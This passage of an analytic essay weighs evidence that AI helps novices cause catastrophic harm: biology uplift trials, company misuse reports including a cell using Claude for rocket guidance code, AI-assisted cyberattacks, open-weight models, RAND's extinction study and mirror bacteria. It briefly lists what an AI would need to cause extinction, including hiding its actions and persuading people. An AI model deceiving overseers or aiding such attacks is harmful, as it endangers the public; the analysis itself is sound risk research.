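Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for work done on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had at most half an hour for each question.

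Better models can't explain the gap, since both teams used models from around the middle of 2025. The two studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which a language model can produce by itself, and models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, people had to know what to ask, judge the reply, carry it out by hand and notice when something had gone wrong, over several weeks. Those with AI still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and their opinion of the models fell between the second week and the eighth.

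Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. The laboratory trial shows that an attempt can still fall far short of success. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed both studies and others, find that AI does provide uplift, but mainly on digital tasks.

The laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that AI made a difference, because only nine people finished, far too few to detect a moderate effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks, and more people in the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

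Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

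Even the top of that range is far below the twentyfold increase in the invented example of 200 attackers. In that example, a 1.42-fold increase would raise the risk of extinction from 0.002% to about 0.003%, and a 2.62-fold increase to about 0.005%. But those multiples are for novices using models that are about eighteen months old.

### Rereading the trial

Some people thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge is the real barrier, while others replied that the models weren't good enough yet. To find out, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings on one of the core tasks, which began with choosing materials, a step that a person could do entirely at a computer.

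Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but only 29 people ended up with materials and a method that could have worked. Many of the 56 had requested right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on work may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29). The original count implied a rate of 21 per cent (12 of 56), which made most of the failures seem to lie in the hands-on work.

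The models had frequently given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

This attributes part of the failure to the models' advice rather than the novices' manual skill, and the advice is the part most likely to improve with each new model. A barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41 per cent may also be too high, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice that newer models give but did not observe novices following it. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than either side's interpretation of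 the old one.

### Misuse in practice

Most evidence of what people try to do with AI on their own initiative comes from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of researchers using Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two involved venoms and toxins. In one case, a model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. In another, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, which helped mostly with clerical work.

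None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm or that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the five cases had to a state weapons programme. Koblentz thought the scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions might indicate secrecy, or just that they wanted the best tools.

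The five cases involved trained people working faster. Amodei's argument about motive and ability concerns untrained people, and none of them appear here. Their absence is weak evidence that untrained people are not using AI this way, because Anthropic sees only its own service and selected its most notable cases.

Another case in the same document is relevant to AI Impacts' version of the argument, which concerns projects that few people would join. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Without AI, the cell would have had to recruit people for this work. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

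Companies also formally assess how much help their models could give. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September, its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

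Part of this is precaution. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025 were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. That doesn't mean it has found that today's models can give such help. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, responding to the five cases, pointed out that no American policy requires companies to make these assessments.

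### Cyberattacks

Wider access is easiest to see in cyberattacks, which can be carried out entirely on a computer and require no manual skill. By September 2026, five months after Bengio and other scientists warned about state-level methods, Anthropic was describing a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator who had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says each campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

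Cyberattacks rose sharply that autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase from September in attacks by people using AI. The centre called these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI is a suspected factor in many of these breaches.

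This is good evidence for the access premise but offers little support for the speed premise, because the attackers mostly used known techniques. New techniques may follow, since OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and that it meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The harm Anthropic describes consists mainly of espionage, theft and extortion, which are far less severe than a global catastrophe.

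### How long restrictions last

The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models as well as illicitly resold access to closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

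Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on a written test of molecular biology. All 13 scored between 43 and 59 per cent, and a score of 33 per cent is better than the median expert's. Reflection AI rates the biological-weapons risk of its own model, Beam, as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. By that standard, every new release could receive the same rating while open-weight models as a group became steadily more dangerous.

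Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag in helping with known biological weapons. If that lag is also three to seven months, open-weight models would match Claude Opus 5.5 between December 2026 and April 2027, and Anthropic's refusals and filters would have delayed access to that level of help by a few months.

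## Whether such tools could end humanity, and whether defences would keep up

If refusals and filters hold back a dangerous capability for only a few months, the risk depends largely on how destructive the available tools can be and on what else would stop them. In the earlier example of 200 attackers, the estimated risk of extinction depended heavily on the share of successful attacks that end humanity, which sceptics think is tiny.

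### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society.

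They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed all but one person in a million would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that someone could probably design a pathogen with near-total lethality, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the attacker would still have to reach them. They could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

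Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But far more potent greenhouse gases exist, and a quantity smaller than the world's annual plastic output would make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the team was unclear about what AI would contribute. The team could therefore rule out only one of its three scenarios, which is less comforting than the sceptical tone of Vermeer's article suggests.

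Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human support. The team considered an AI acting for itself, whereas the argument from catastrophic tools usually concerns human attackers. Human attackers would already have the goal, and AI labour might reduce their need to persuade helpers. But they would find it much harder to keep going, because they would have to pursue the last survivors after losing the electricity, transport and communications they relied on.

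RAND also concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. If that is right, AI Impacts' version of the argument about accidents does not establish that an accident with these tools could plausibly cause extinction, although one could still cause a global catastrophe.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objecting mainly that an AI could take control of humanity without killing many people, and then do as it liked. This doesn't affect the argument from catastrophic tools, which does not need an AI that takes over. The group's more relevant objection is that a future attacker would not be confined to three known methods. AI Impacts explicitly includes technologies that nobody has thought of yet. No study of existing methods could answer this objection, so it is a reason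 for uncertainty about the result, not evidence that a deadlier method exists.

Sceptics also have some support from history. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that Ord lists facts sceptics also accept, such as laboratory leaks and the falling cost of biotechnology, but never shows how they add up to such a high number. Ord himself notes that the great plagues killed 25 to 50 per cent of people in some regions without bringing down civilisation across a continent. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert Thorstad quotes judged that in twenty years it produced nothing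 that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

Thorstad is right that Ord's figure needs more support than the book gives it. But his evidence is mostly about past technology, while the argument is about what future technology could do. One reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. The same reader pointed out that Covid-19 is a poor model for the worst pandemics because it killed only a small fraction of those it infected. These replies weaken the case for a very low estimate, but they don't justify Ord's figure of 1 in 30.

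### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium is the leading candidate for a tool that we can learn little about from history. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural amino acids are almost exclusively left-handed and natural sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one.

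Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to deal with natural bacteria and might all fail against a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment as an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work against it. According to WHO, new treatments for people should be possible but very hard to deliver in time, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

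In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries described this danger in the journal *Science*. They urged people not to create mirror organisms, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. *The Independent* quoted them as saying they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

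If the scientists' fears are justified, mirror bacteria would remove two of the obstacles that RAND identified. Isolation would protect a community much less well if the bacteria were established in its surroundings and attacking its crops, and nobody would have to want extinction. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about a "curious scientist" as well as terrorists and rogue states, which makes the accident version of the argument relevant again.

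However, the scientists could be unable to rule this out and still think it very unlikely, and nobody can settle the matter by making the organism. WHO says the ability to make one is likely to be at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation of the scientists' case, gives 10 to 30 years.

Only well-funded laboratories could therefore build one at first, so this example depends more on AI speeding up research than on AI widening access. *Biological risk from the mirror world* estimates that mirror life is decades away, explicitly excluding any acceleration by AI. However, BBC Science Focus quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board as warning in March 2026 that further progress could increase the range of actors able to attempt it.

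The case also shows that people can spot a catastrophic tool before it exists. Some researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed the warning once they understood the danger. But *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that by July governments had still not set out any policy response.

### Collapse without extinction

A weapon that left survivors could still cause an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered. RAND's team accepted part of this point, writing that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction risk might be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. Ord attributes most of the existential risk from natural pandemics to a permanent collapse of civilisation.

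Thorstad answers that this states what Ord has to prove but does not prove it. The historical plagues are the best evidence of recovery, but they are not very close parallels, because they killed at most about half the people in a region and left much of the world's knowledge and trade intact. No society has had to recover from the loss of 99 per cent of the world's people. If permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, a weapon would not have to kill everyone to cause one, but there is even less evidence about recovery from losses on that scale than about how lethal a weapon could be.

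### Attack and defence

Sceptics also expect AI to help defenders, an objection that AI Impacts itself raises. How much AI would help them depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit that harm.

The balance between attack and defence differs from one technology to another. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers at once, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the cyberattacks that the British agency saw in autumn 2026. Amodei thinks biology favours attackers. An infectious agent spreads by itself, while people have to quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations.

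Delivering a countermeasure sooner can greatly reduce the number of infections. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infections and the number doubles every five days until a countermeasure arrives. If that takes 100 days, there will be about 105 million infections by then. If AI helps to deliver the countermeasure in 60 days, there will be about 410,000, or 256 times fewer. This is a strong argument for using AI in defence if research takes most of the time, but faster research will help much less if the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distribution.

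The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people change their behaviour when they are frightened. Thorstad cites an estimate that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province had reduced Covid-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Those measures required no new science and gave researchers more time.

Some writers doubt that AI will strengthen defences before it increases the danger. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that faster research of all kinds brings people closer to the knowledge needed to make extinction-level pathogens. An AI model that refused every request for help making a weapon could still bring that knowledge closer by advancing biology. The same model would also advance medicine, so this argument does not show that attackers gain more than defenders.

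Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not rely on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly contrasts adaptation with the usual approach of controlling what models can do and who may use them.

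Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this limits its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether testing can become faster and more efficient. The example counts against expecting defences to keep up automatically, because vaccine makers need a licence and safety trials that weapon makers can do without. Attackers do face other bottlenecks, such as getting materials and working in secret, and defenders can deliberately make these harder to overcome.

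Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one defence. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. These checks work whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

The weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. According to Ord, as cited by Thorstad, many companies screened orders voluntarily, but only about 80 per cent of orders were checked at all, and future technology might make checking harder. Screening 80 per cent of orders would not necessarily stop 80 per cent of attackers, because an attacker may deliberately choose a company that does not screen. This gap is the main argument for making screening a legal duty everywhere. In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a hypothetical legal duty to screen across the major economies.

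### Whether AI is special

Many technologies speed up science, and as AI Impacts notes, it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others. The internet made a vast technical literature available to anyone, including people with terrible intentions. Someone could have made the argument from catastrophic tools about the internet in 1995, with the same premises about speed and access, but no global catastrophe has followed. The argument gives a reason to think AI increases the danger, but it doesn't show whether the increase is large or negligible.

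Those who think AI is different usually point to its breadth, its speed and the small number of people it requires. Breadth does little to distinguish AI, since electricity and computers also helped almost every science. Speed is a better reason, but the evidence from protein design covers only one stage of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that its use lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. It describes a sepsis-detection tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

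Much of that lag comes from safety requirements, which a terrorist would ignore. But a tool that performed well in tests could also perform badly in practice for an attacker, who would have fewer chances to discover the problem.

AI differs most from earlier technologies in how many people a project needs. A library or search engine only gives people information, whereas AI can also do some of the work, as it did for the rocket engineers in Yemen. A survey of the field by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training, and that fully automated research may be possible within a decade. NTI warns that such systems will need deliberately designed safeguards, because there may be no human present to notice harmful work. NTI's findings support AI Impacts' point about projects that few people would join.

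AI cannot yet replace a whole research team, however. When Kapoor and colleagues gave frontier AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and that its performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind. Developing a new weapon in secret, with few chances to test it, is probably an open-ended task.

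If other technologies turned out to be just as dangerous as AI, the case for singling AI out would be weaker, though that would not make AI safe. To decide whether AI deserves special treatment, people need at least a rough estimate of how much risk it adds.

### What forecasters expect

The most relevant estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

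| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a working virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

If the last two rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12 per cent without the safeguards and 4 per cent with them. The experts therefore thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. But one of the safeguards is keeping the weights of the most advanced models private, and capable open-weight models would undermine it.

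Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied that the risk was five times the baseline.

A later study gives a reason to doubt that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. After 65 of the forecasters had seen the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because this panel was different and its definition of an outbreak also included $1 trillion in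 damage. Still, 0.2 per cent is far below 1.5 per cent, which suggests that matching virologists on a written test adds less danger than the first panel supposed.

The forecasters' median estimate changed again, rising to 0.7 per cent, when they assumed that a new trial had found novices five times as likely to succeed with AI. They had also disagreed widely at the outset, when a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more.

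These are forecasts of large epidemics, including accidental ones, and a large epidemic is very far from an existential catastrophe. A death toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, 15 per cent of the world's population, is more than 12,000 times higher. If the annual risk of such an epidemic were 1.5 per cent and one in 1,000 of them ended humanity, the annual risk of extinction from this source would be 0.0015 per cent. If the share were one in a million, the risk would be a thousand times smaller. The forecasts provide no evidence for choosing between these two shares.
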